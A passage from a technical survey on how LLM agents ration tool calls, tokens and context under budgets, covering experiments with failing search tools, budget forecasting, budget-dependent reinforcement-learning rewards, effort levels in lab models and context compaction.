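The opposite problem appears when a tool stops working. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a search tool that can fail without an error message. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs in a collection of ten, and the agent has eight actions, including its final answer. When the tool fails, it returns a paragraph from another question's collection. In some runs it fails throughout, in some it recovers after one, two or three results, in some it breaks at the third result, and in some it always works. An agent therefore does badly if it always gives up quickly or never gives up.

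After each tool result, the researchers asked the model in a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so the question and reply never entered the real run. They tested seven agents, and every one whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Few of the agents acted on this. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answered 1 of 292 questions and kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 1 of 284, but when the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

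It is harder than it looks to show that an agent stops because of the evidence. If the tool fails from the start, the number of useless results grows with time, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action will appear to respond to failure. In a simulation, an agent that followed only the clock scored +0.5 on the researchers' first measure, which compared how often agents answered after long and short runs of failures. They therefore compared decisions at the same step:

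$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - \Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

Suppose two runs have each received five results. In the first run, the agent called all five useless. In the second, it called only the second result useful, so its current streak of useless results is three. An agent that decides when to stop only by counting results is equally likely to answer in both runs, which makes $\Delta$ zero. An agent that gives up after five useless results in a row answers only in the first, which makes $\Delta$ positive. An agent that answers because it already has something useful is more likely to answer in the second, which makes $\Delta$ negative. The researchers combined these comparisons over decisions after three to six results, and left out the last action because any agent might answer there.

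Without help, $\Delta$ was between −0.02 and −0.11 for the four open models. A negative value could just mean that agents sensibly answer once they have evidence, so the researchers also fitted a model that separates the effect of evidence from the effect of useless results. For the three models with seven or eight billion parameters, each further useless result lowered the probability of answering by about 0.01 or 0.02. The pattern held on 300 new questions.

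### A deadline and a rule

Zhang and colleagues then told the agent in the prompt that it had eight actions, that it could answer from memory and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. They also showed it the number of actions remaining after every result. In a separate condition, the harness removed the search tools after the agent called five results in a row useless, and the agent then had to answer. Success here is an average over the six patterns of tool failure, and the last two columns cover only runs in which the tool failed throughout.

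| Model | Success, no help | Success, stated budget | Success, enforced rule | Typical answering action with the budget stated, 8 → 16 actions | Tool calls with the budget stated, 8 → 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 |
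| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 |

Stating the budget helped every model, about as much as the enforced rule did for most of them and much more for Qwen2.5-7B. But when the researchers doubled the budget, the three smallest models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made roughly twice as many tool calls, without improving their success with a dead tool (Qwen3-8B went from 20.3% to 18.3%). They had learned from the prompt when they had to answer, and they waited until then. The enforced rule raised success with a dead tool for every model, and under it, doubling the budget did not change when the models stopped. These results matter more than the rule's $\Delta$ of +0.33 to +0.37, which the rule more or less guarantees.

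The budget prompt gave the agent no reason to save calls, so waiting until the deadline was reasonable. The researchers therefore deducted 0.05 points per call, with a correct answer worth one point. The three smallest models still answered at the deadline and did no better than with the budget alone. When the researchers stated the five-result rule in words, only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it, and only partly. Showing the agents a running count of their useless results didn't make them use it to decide when to stop either.

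Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3-32B with a stated budget answered around the sixth action, but $\Delta$ was 0.00, and doubling the budget led to 46% more calls with no gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best when its prompt stated both the budget and the price per call. On 200 questions, it succeeded on 66.3%, against 61.1% with the enforced rule and 51.8% with no help, though the first of these runs also got a fix for badly formatted replies. It answered on 98.5% of questions with a dead tool, typically at the seventh action, but no more often after a long streak of failures than after a short one. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, but it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer.

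One of the seven agents, Search-R1, bears directly on whether outcome rewards teach rationing. Its developers trained this seven-billion-parameter model to search by reinforcement learning, partly on questions from the same dataset. When its search tool didn't work, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. It was no more likely to answer when the tool had been failing for longer. Training to search clearly hadn't taught it when to give up, though this is a single small model and its judgments were unreliable. It also called 89% of genuine results useless.

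The enforced rule can also lower success. When the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7%, because the harness forced an answer just before the next search would have worked. With only a stated budget, the same model scored 39.7%, so waiting for the deadline worked better in that case. The best time to quit depends on how often failed tools recover. The researchers set that rate in their test, but a developer would have to estimate it for real tools.

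### Putting the budget in the search procedure

A harness can also ration gradually. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, had an untrained model explore a question as a tree, in which each branch is a different line of search. After every step, the same model scores how much the step added. The harness then chooses which branch to extend, with a probability proportional to

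$$V^{1/r},$$

where $V$ is the branch's score and $r$ is the fraction of the budget remaining. (If tokens are scarcer than tool calls, $r$ is the token fraction, and the reverse.) Take two branches with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, the harness picks the better branch 67% of the time. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and it picks the better branch 94% of the time.

The method was tested with two open models of 20 and 30 billion parameters on four sets of questions that need several searches. With at most five calls, the 20-billion model got 33.8% of answers exactly right, while repeated attempts with a majority vote got 33.4% with twenty calls. Another test added the parts one at a time, with a limit of ten calls. Majority voting scored 26.8%, a tree explored at random 21.5%, a tree with scores 30.9%, and the full method, in which the remaining budget sets the exponent,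 38.8%. Using the remaining budget therefore added 7.9 points to the same tree with the same scores, an effect the tracker experiments did not isolate.

This works even if the model doesn't ration, because the formula does. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) reports more mixed results for a similar controller, which decides whether to search, split the question or answer. Across three models and four budget levels, the gains came mainly from better choices under strict budgets, and a larger budget didn't always help.

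### Forecasting the rest of a run

An agent also has to forecast what it still needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues test this by replaying recorded runs that had no budget limit. At each turn of the replay, the model saw how much it had used so far, then either gave a range for what it still needed or declared the task impossible. The researchers tested five large models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) on box-pushing puzzles, web search, bug fixing and the warehouse simulation.

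The score for a range $[L, H]$, when the true remaining amount is $R$ and the run succeeds, is

$$S = \mathbf{1}[L \le R \le H] \cdot \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{H - L}{R}\right).$$

If the agent will need 1,000 more tokens, a range of 800 to 1,100 scores 0.7 because it includes the true value and its width is 30% of that value. A range of 500 to 1,500 also includes the true value but scores zero because its width equals that value. A range of 600 to 700 scores zero because it misses the true value.

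Most of the ranges that models gave for what they still needed did not contain the true figure. The best model on bug fixing, GPT-5.2 Instant, gave a range that contained it 44.3% of the time, and the best on web search, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so 36.5% of the time. In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Within a task, the weaker models tended to be more optimistic.

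Success at a task was a poor guide to forecasting accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed the most bugs (71.9%, against 57.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant), but its ranges contained the true value only 30.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation, but they describe estimation as the accuracy of the ranges in one place and as predictions of success or failure in another. The warehouse simulation has no success rate, so only 15 combinations can be included. For those, the published results give a correlation of about 0.44 between success and the accuracy of the ranges. Without Qwen3-235B, which did worst at nearly everything, the correlation among the remaining four models is about zero.

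In the warehouse simulation, the agent runs a consumer-electronics distributor with $500,000 in cash and a warehouse for 50,000 units. Demand comes from 22 weeks of real sales at five retailers. Products take 25 to 45 days to manufacture, then about 32 days to arrive by sea or 6 by air. The agent pays the factory 30% on ordering and the rest on completion, but retailers pay 30 days after delivery, so the firm can run out of cash even when it is selling well. Lin and colleagues pair each recorded run with a cash target and three limits, chosen so that half the targets are reachable, and ask the model whether the run can still meet them.

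They also compared the models with simple extrapolation. A firm that has spent $400,000 after 4 of 11 turns would, at that rate, spend another $700,000. The models mostly beat extrapolation at estimating warehouse space, especially early in a run, but extrapolation was often as good for total spending. A developer could easily give an agent that estimate.

Models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that ended in failure, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On web search, three of the five models never correctly predicted a failure.

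Even so, the warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the model's first "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are this large despite the late recognition because a single early warning ends a run, even if the model would have been optimistic again at the next turn. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most, but it gave a false alarm at 6.6% of the points checked in successful runs. The calculation leaves out the tokens needed to ask for a forecast at every turn, so the real savings would be smaller. There was almost nothing to save on web search, where runs are short.

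### What training changed in the forecasts

Lin and colleagues also trained small models to forecast, using about 800 examples from simpler box-pushing puzzles. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% at predicting whether a run would succeed within its limit. The researchers conclude that the model already had most of the ability and needed to learn the format. That is plausible, but it could also have learned to recognize puzzles on which runs tend to fail.

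Predicting the amount was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time. After supervised training and then reinforcement learning, they contained it 47% of the time, and the middle of the range was typically 28% away from the true figure. When the ranges in the training examples extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true figure, the model's ranges contained it more than 90% of the time but were too wide to be useful. When they extended 100 tokens either side, the model's ranges contained the true figure 47% of the time before any reinforcement learning, with a typical error of 49%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have centred the ranges better without making them contain the true figure more often.

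Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage failed. The reward was up to 1.8 for a tight, correct range and 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible", a ratio meant to discourage models from answering "impossible" every time. The untrained model rarely produced a valid range, so it ended up either answering "impossible" every time or producing badly formatted answers.

The 47% figure applies to the puzzles. With the same method, the ranges contained the true value 56.7% of the time on web search and 78.5% on warehouse costs, but never on bug fixing. A model trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of its reward. The training taught models to predict spending in recorded runs, but the researchers didn't test whether an agent with better forecasts would spend differently.

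### When a budget helps and when it becomes a quota

The search agents in Liu and colleagues' tests and the small models in Zhang and colleagues' tests made opposite mistakes. When they couldn't see a budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after 14 of 100 searches, and the small models searched until the harness cut them off. Showing the limit moved both stopping points towards it. This helped Gemini because more searching could still find the answer. It also helped the small models at first, because answering on the last action is better than not answering, but giving them more actions after that only led to more useless searches.

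Part of the difference comes from the task. In customer service, an agent with 50 calls available used fewer than seven, with or without the tracker, because the conversation ends when the customer has what they asked for. An open-ended search has no such end, so if the agent can't judge when more searching is no longer useful, the limit is its only signal to stop. Bug fixing falls between the two. Passing tests can show that the work is done, but agents that never get the tests to pass run into the cap, and a running count helped most in those cases.

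The wording of the prompt probably matters too. The tracker includes guidelines on what to do at each budget level, while Zhang and colleagues' prompt gives only a deadline and a scoring rule. An agent that follows the tracker's guidelines may only be carrying out a rationing policy that Liu and colleagues wrote. Written advice might not help the smallest models, since most of them didn't follow a one-sentence stopping rule.

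Model size is the hardest factor to judge, because it varies along with the task across these studies. Liu and colleagues used no small models, and the clearest evidence of agents using up a quota comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters. The results for Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that larger models wait less for the deadline, though neither model stopped because of the evidence when its budget was stated. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give small and large models the same tasks with a running count and no advice, and vary only the stated number.

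Until someone runs that test, the safest reading is that agents without budget training can use a budget to avoid missing a deadline, and that the larger ones can sometimes use it to search more widely. They find it harder to decide that the next call isn't worth making, because they have to predict what it will achieve, and even the large models in *BAGEN* were too optimistic about how near they were to finishing. Prompting has done little to fix this in small models, so the remaining options are to put the decision in the harness, as Li and colleagues did, or to train the agent with a reward that depends on the budget.

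## Training agents with rewards that depend on the budget

Developers first wrote budgets into rewards to control the length of single answers. Lamb and colleagues' history describes L1, a 2025 project by Aggarwal and Welleck that trained reasoning models to keep to a token budget. BudgetThinker, from the same year, trained a model on a range of token budgets and inserted markers as it wrote to show how many tokens it had left. DAPO, a reinforcement-learning system, uses one fixed cap and a penalty that grows as an answer nears it. If the cap is 20,000 tokens and the penalty starts at 16,000, an answer of 18,000 tokens loses half a point and one of 20,000 loses a full point, when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1.

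An agent has a harder problem, because it must spread one budget over many turns without knowing what later turns will require. Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, published the most direct test so far of whether training can teach this. They trained the same models with eleven rewards, one that depends only on success and ten that also depend on the budget.

### How the experiment works

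The models are two versions of Qwen3.5, with four and nine billion parameters. Most of the training takes place in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, such as those for music, payments and messages. The agent gets a request, writes a block of Python code that operates the apps, reads the output, and repeats until it calls a function to declare the task complete. The budget limits steps (one per block of code), calls or tokens. Requests for documentation count as calls.

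The second environment, BabyAI, is a grid world with doors and objects, and the agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of it. The budget is a number of turns. The agent can send several moves in one turn, but it doesn't see the results until all of them are finished, and one invalid move wastes the whole turn.

To choose the budgets for AppWorld, the researchers first trained the control agent on success alone and measured how many steps it used. They then set six training budgets at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of those step counts. For the larger model, these are 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps. Only about one in a hundred of the control's runs fits into 10 steps, so an agent has to work differently to succeed under the tightest budgets. The choice of budgets also accounts for some of the control's poor compliance. If the control ignores the stated budget, it should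 stay within 10 steps about 1% of the time and within 29 steps about 90% of the time.

In training, each group of eight runs shares a task and a budget, so the algorithm never compares a run that has a 10-step budget with one that has a 29-step budget. Under nine of the ten budget rewards, a run can continue past its budget, up to 40 turns for the larger model and 50 for the smaller one.

All the agents, including the control, see the same running count of their budget, which also shows how far over they are once they exceed it. The prompt also includes advice for each kind of budget. Under a step budget, the agent should put several independent calls into one block. Under a call budget, it should avoid looking up the same thing twice. Under a token budget, it should announce how many tokens each turn will use and keep to that number. The researchers didn't test the advice separately from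 the count, so their results are for the two together.

### Ten ways to charge for overspending

Let $R$ be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u = C/B_0$ be the share of the budget it used. The overrun is $v = \max(0,\, u-1)$, so a run that uses 12 steps of a 10-step budget has $u = 1.2$ and $v = 0.2$. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The table lists each reward, its value for a run that exceeds the budget by 20%, and how well agents trained with it did.

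| Reward | Formula | Solved, 20% over | Unsolved, 20% over | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | $R - \tfrac12\min(v,1)$, minus a learned price (up to 0.5) if over budget | 0.90 to 0.40 | −0.10 to −0.60 | 2.92 |
| Gate | $R$ if within budget, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | $R - \min(1,\, u/2)$ | 0.40 | −0.60 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R + 1 - 2\sigma(2v)$ | 0.80 | −0.20 | 3.82 |
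| Sigmoid | $R - \sigma(2(u-1))$ | 0.40 | −0.60 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | $R\,e^{-2v}$ | 0.67 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | $R$ if within budget, otherwise −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | $R$, minus a learned price (up to 1) if over budget | 1 to 0 | 0 to −1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | $R$, with the run stopped at the budget | 0 (never finishes) | 0 | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | $R - \tfrac12\min(v,1)$ | 0.90 | −0.10 | 14.01 |

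A reward's shortfall is how far its within-budget success falls below that of the best reward at the same budget. Lamb and colleagues average the shortfall over budgets and then over eight settings (three AppWorld budgets and BabyAI, each with two model sizes).

Gate makes the smallest change to ordinary training. It is still an all-or-nothing outcome reward, but the agent must solve the task within the budget to earn it. Gate-Neg also penalizes any overrun, which can make an agent overly cautious. Suppose an agent near its limit can stop with the task unsolved, or continue with probability $p$ of finishing in time and overrun otherwise. Under Gate-Neg, stopping earns 0 and continuing earns $p - (1-p)$ on average, so continuing scores better only if $p$ is above one half. Under Gate, an overrun earns 0, the same as stopping, so continuing never scores worse.

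Linear-Mag, which adapts DAPO's penalty, errs in the other direction. If an agent reaches its limit and needs another 20% to finish, continuing earns it $p - 0.1$ on average, where $p$ is its chance of solving the task, so it should continue whenever that chance is above 10%. The penalty also stops growing once a run has used twice its budget, and a solved task earns at least 0.5 however far the run goes over. This probably explains why Linear-Mag has by far the largest shortfall, since tasks solved over budget get no credit in the test.

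Linear-Cost and Sigmoid also penalize steps within the budget. A solved run that uses 80% of its budget earns about 0.60 under either. Under Linear-Cost, the penalty per step shrinks as the budget grows, from 0.05 with a budget of 10 to about 0.017 with a budget of 30. Like any step penalty, it can favor giving up early. An agent that gives up after using a tenth of its budget scores −0.05, while one that uses the whole budget scores $p - 0.5$ on average, where $p$ is its chance of solving the task. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.45. Even so, Linear-Cost had the third-smallest shortfall, so this incentive doesn't seem to have done much damage on these tasks.

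Rate and Dual learn the price during training. They start from a constrained problem, like the constrained Markov decision processes described earlier, but they limit how often the agent overspends instead of its average cost, and they do so separately for each budget. The agent may go over in at most 5% of runs at each budget, so it can't make up for breaking tight budgets by staying within loose ones. If $\hat p_b$ is the share of runs in a batch that overspend at budget $b$, the price $\Lambda_b$ changes after the batch to

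$$\Lambda_b + 0.06\,(\hat p_b - 0.05)$$

for the larger model, and it can't fall below zero or rise above a cap. Prices start at zero. If half the runs at a budget of 10 steps go over, the price for that budget rises by 0.027 each time the budget appears in a batch, and under Rate it would take 37 such updates to reach the cap of 1. The larger model trains for only 120 updates, so early in training Rate is close to rewarding success alone.

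Rate also penalizes small and large overruns equally. If all eight runs in a group overspend and fail, they receive the same penalty, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Dual adds Linear-Mag's penalty, so a failed run 10% over budget scores 0.35 more than one 80% over. Each penalty does badly alone, with shortfalls of 7.46 and 14.01 points, but together they have the smallest shortfall of all. Lamb and colleagues explain this by Rate's lack of information about the size of an overrun. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gate also ignores the size of an overrun, and an agent trained with it learns nothing from a group in which every run overspends and fails, yet Gate came second.

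### What the agents learned

The untrained models did poorly even though they could see the budget. With 36 steps, the larger one solved 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training on success alone helped, but this control largely ignored the stated budget. The agents trained with the stronger budget rewards did better than the control on both within-budget success and natural compliance.

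The agents differed most clearly in how many calls they made per step. Under step budgets, the larger model's control made about one call per step at every budget. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step with 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. At 1.9 calls per step, a 10-step budget allows 19 calls instead of 10.

The untrained model already grouped its calls to some extent, averaging 1.45 per step at a budget of 15, while the control averaged 1.03. Training on success alone seems to have removed a habit that saves steps. This may be because of the prompt, where the general instructions tell the agent to write small chunks of code and make sure everything works before any irreversible change, while the budget text tells it to group calls. If only success counts, the agent loses nothing by working in small, careful steps and has no reason to group calls,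 whereas a reward that depends on the budget gives it a reason.

The averages for calls per step include only runs that finished within budget, which somewhat exaggerates the trend. At a budget of 10, runs with few calls per step are more likely to exceed the budget and be excluded. This can't explain the whole result, because the same filter applies to the control, which stayed near one call per step.

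The total number of steps and tokens used is better evidence of rationing, because it covers all runs. With the budget rewards, the larger model generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger and when the task was harder, most clearly on hard tasks. When the researchers also counted successes that went over budget, agents that used more steps and tokens generally solved more tasks, so the extra use was helping.

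Call budgets had much less effect. The number of calls rose sharply with task difficulty but changed little with the stated budget. An agent can save steps by grouping calls and save tokens by reasoning less, but it can save calls only by doing without some information or action. Most of the calls may have been necessary, which would have left little to ration.

In some recorded runs, agents planned around their budget. In one BabyAI task with a budget of seven turns, the larger model estimated that it needed at most five, sent the seven moves needed to reach the second of two doors as one block, and finished in four turns. In an AppWorld run with two of 15 steps left, it grouped several deletions into one block. These are selected examples, but they fit the averages.

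The experiments don't include the sharper comparison from the first section, which would tell an agent that it has ten steps or thirty and stop it at ten either way. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain at a given budget comes from responding to the stated budget and how much from being more efficient in general. The changes in resource use suggest that responding to the stated budget accounts for some of the gain, at least for steps and tokens.

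No reward was best at every budget. Sigmoid-Gate had the highest success rate most often, at 20.1% of the budgets tested. Gate was most often close to the best, but it came within two points of the highest success rate only 39.8% of the time. Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, as expected from its harsh penalty, but it lost some successes. The ranking comes mostly from one training run per reward and setting. When the researchers repeated the training twice for two of the rewards, the three Linear-Mag agents differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets and the three Sigmoid-Gate agents by a few. The difference between Dual and Gate is too small to be meaningful, but the one between Gate and Linear-Mag is probably real.

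### Is a cutoff enough?

Trunc matters most for whether outcome rewards alone can teach rationing, because it rewards only success, varies the budget between episodes and lets the agent see the budget. In theory, a cutoff gives the agent a reason to ration under these conditions. Trunc had the second-largest shortfall of the ten, at 7.56 points.

It is less clear whether Trunc beats the control. Lamb and colleagues plot the success of both but leave the control out of their summary scores. They claim an improvement over the control only for the stronger budget rewards, and say that some rewards fail to beat it in some settings. Trunc may well be one of these rewards, given its rank.

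Gate beats Trunc by 4.2 points, which is puzzling because the two rewards give every run the same score. Suppose eight agents attempt a task with a budget of 15 steps. Three solve it in time, three would solve it in 17 to 20 steps, and two never would. The three late successes score zero under Gate, and they also score zero under Trunc because the harness stops them at step 15. Under both rewards, the average is 0.375, the runs that finish in time get an advantage of +0.625, and the other five get −0.375.

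Under Gate, a late run continues to step 20, and its last five steps also receive the −0.375. Lamb and colleagues argue that this teaches the agent about its actions beyond the budget, which Trunc removes from the training data.

In principle, the steps an agent takes after exceeding its budget should teach it nothing on average. The run's score is zero whatever the agent does, so the algorithm discourages whichever moves come next, good and bad alike. Making one move less likely makes the others more likely, and over many runs the effects cancel. The researchers' code differs from this ideal in three ways, any of which could make the additional steps matter. It limits the size of each update, goes over each batch twice for the larger model, and drops some runs with negative advantages so that such runs make up at most a quarter of the batch. The gap could also be partly noise, although this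 is less likely because the gap is an average over eight settings.

Whatever the cause, a developer can get better results from the same outcome signal by letting training runs exceed the budget and giving those runs no credit, instead of cutting them off as Trunc does. This takes more compute because Trunc's runs are shorter. Letting runs continue also shows whether the agent has learned to stop, since an agent always trained under a cutoff complies automatically.

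### New budgets, new tasks

Lamb and colleagues tested budgets that never appeared in training, because an agent could learn a separate habit for each of the six training budgets without learning to ration. For steps on the larger model, these included values between the training budgets, such as 12 and 20, and values outside their range, such as 4 and 36. The agents with the stronger rewards kept their advantage.

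The advantage also persisted on a harder set of 417 AppWorld tasks that includes apps the agents had never seen. The larger model's success kept rising as the budget grew past 29 steps, the most it had been given in training. The last test used ASTRA, a benchmark of 3,116 scenarios involving email, calendars, messages and contacts (a different project from the ASTRA training recipe mentioned earlier). The researchers gave the agents between 2 and 14 steps and no additional training. Success rose with the budget and then levelled off, and the agents generally stayed ahead of the untrained model and the control.

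These results are useful, but the new tasks resembled the old ones in important ways. The researchers adapted ASTRA so that agents operated it by writing Python, as in AppWorld, and they reused the wording of the step budget. In both benchmarks, an assistant handles someone's digital chores. They trained a separate agent for each environment and resource, and no agent had to handle two budgets at once or a resource it hadn't trained on. Each budget was fixed at the start of the run, so no agent had to adjust to a change partway through.

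Both models are also small by current standards and come from one family. Each had only 512 or 768 tokens available for reasoning. Larger models might need less training to use a budget, as the tests of untrained agents suggest, or might find cleverer ways to save tokens. None of the rewards produced perfect compliance, so a developer with a strict limit still needs a cutoff.

### Effort levels at large laboratories

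Large developers also put cost into their rewards, but they mostly use it to offer levels of effort that a user can choose. DeepSeek's method appears in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. The system prompt states an effort value from 1 to 100. In training, the reward for each attempt loses

$$\min\!\left(D,\; k(q)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right), \qquad k(q) = k_0\, e^{-(q - q_{\min})/\tau},$$

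where $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L$ is a reference length, $D$ caps the deduction and $k(q)$ is the price of tokens at effort $q$. The price falls exponentially as effort rises. If the lowest training level were 25 and $\tau$ were also 25, tokens at effort 50 would cost 37% of what they cost at 25, and at effort 100 about 5%. As in the experiments above, the algorithm compares attempts only with others at the same setting.

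DeepSeek chose an exponential because it should make length grow steadily with effort. A model that maximizes this reward goes on reasoning until another token adds less to its chance of success than it costs. If the benefit of additional tokens decays exponentially, with a scale of $s$ tokens, the best length is

$$\ell^*(q) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(q - q_{\min}).$$

With $s$ at 10,000 tokens and $\tau$ at 25, each additional 25 points of effort would add about 10,000 tokens. The report presents this as a simplified motivation and doesn't claim that measured lengths follow a straight line. It notes that the formula fails once a run reaches the cap, because additional tokens then bring no further penalty.

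The effort control works smoothly for the most part. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. Success rose from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line. The model used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. Effort values of 60 to 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens of the top setting, and the final step to 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for marginal improvements. In three harnesses, higher effort always made runs longer, but success rose unevenly, sometimes levelling off or falling.

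An effort level sets a trade-off between token use and performance, whereas the budgets in Lamb and colleagues' experiments limit the total amount used. At the same effort of 100, the model averages 11,400 tokens on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and 86,100 on the much harder MathArena Apex. This is sensible, since harder problems deserve more work. But the prompt doesn't state a token limit and the agent isn't shown how many tokens remain, so it can't tell when it is about to run out. Lowering the effort makes the work more likely to fit into 20,000 tokens but doesn't guarantee it.

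Moonshot AI used a different method for Kimi K3, a larger open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026). According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers trained a separate model for each effort level, with a reward that drops abruptly at a limit, and then combined the models. Gate-Neg is based on this reward. The commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports nine of these teacher models, one for each of three effort levels in each of three domains (general, agentic and coding). A single model then learned to imitate all nine, which is called distillation. Kimi (2026) announced at launch that the model would use maximum effort by default and that low- and high-effort modes would follow.

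A teacher trained under only one limit can learn a fixed habit, like an agent that always trains with a cap of 150 turns. The final model then needs to learn only which habit goes with which level. This may be enough for a model with three settings, but it is weaker evidence of rationing than adjusting to a budget the model has never seen.

DeepSeek also penalizes latency when it trains agents to work in teams, where a lead agent gives tasks to other agents that work alongside it. The reward combines success, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and the latency penalty. The trainer calculates latency from the longest chain of work in which each piece had to wait for the one before. If two helpers work in parallel for six and ten minutes, the penalty counts ten minutes, not sixteen. The trainer estimates most of this time from token counts at fixed speeds, so that a busy server doesn't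 distort the penalty. In preliminary tests, teams beat single agents at every deadline, for example scoring 30.0% against 20.4% after eight hours on a benchmark that involves rebuilding programs. The tests didn't compare teams with and without the penalty, so they don't show its effect.

### When a penalty on calls goes too far

Penalizing each tool call is the most obvious way to make an agent economical, but it can also teach the agent not to ask for help it needs. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) trained small reasoning models that can query external models when their own knowledge runs out. The reward subtracts a penalty for this help, scaled by a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The models learned to ask several questions in sequence at every value, so a moderate penalty didn't stop them from using outside help. It mostly changed the kind of help they used, with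 more use of the expensive options at 0.05. The eight-billion-parameter version scored 22.19%, matching the larger Qwen3-14B at 1.4 times lower serving cost.

A stronger penalty could discourage careful attempts, because training compares attempts with each other. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each unit of outside help subtracts 0.1, and four attempts at a question are all correct. Three of them use one unit of help and score 0.9, and the fourth uses five and scores 0.5. The average is 0.8, so the fourth attempt gets an advantage of −0.3, and the algorithm makes everything it did less likely, including the queries that led to a correct answer. The developer wants this if one unit of help is enough for nearly any such question, but if the other three attempts were lucky guesses, training has discouraged the only careful one.

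When one variant of the ASTRA training recipe rewarded only sub-tasks solved per call, agents started to avoid their tools. A reward gated on the budget doesn't discourage tool calls within the budget, because a solved task gets a reward of 1 whether the agent made three calls or thirty, as long as thirty was within the budget. But it also gives the agent no reason to leave any of the budget unused.

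## Learning to manage a limited context window

An agent can't get back a step or dollar it has spent, but it can free context space through compaction, which loses detail. Rationing context therefore mostly means choosing when to compact and how much.

An agent has to choose what to keep in its context before it knows what later steps will need. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a summary can't depend on a question that arrives after the agent has written it. Deployed agents also write each new summary from the previous one, so a detail that one summary omits is missing from all the later ones.

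Keeping old material too long is also a mistake, because it fills the window and can mislead the model. But Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *StateComp* that keeping something useless mainly wastes tokens, while deleting something useful can ruin later steps. An agent needs an error trace while it is looking for the cause, but the trace is mostly useless once the agent has written the cause down. The researchers labelled 244,526 pairs of a past interaction and a later moment in the same run, and judged that the agent could safely replace the interaction at that moment in only 15,633 pairs, about 6%.

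Most harnesses compress the context when the window is nearly full, usually at 90–95% according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). Among the coding agents surveyed in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all summarize at a token threshold, while Cline has a tool that lets the model request a summary. With a fixed threshold, the harness rations the context and the model only writes the summary.

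### One decision in ContextBudget

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBudget*, trained search agents to decide for themselves how much history to compress. When a search result comes back, the harness holds it and first tells the agent how long it is. At step $t$ the agent sees its reasoning so far, the length of the result it hasn't read yet, and the remaining space

$$r_t = B - |C_t|,$$

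where $B$ is the context limit and $|C_t|$ is the length of its current context.

Suppose the limit is 8,192 tokens. The harness sets aside 1,000 as a safety margin, which leaves 7,192. If the history takes up 4,000 tokens and the new result will take 1,500, the prompt states that 1,692 tokens, or 23.5%, will remain once the result is in. The history consists of numbered blocks, and the agent has three options:

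- It can keep every block.
- It can name some of the blocks and write a shorter text to replace them.
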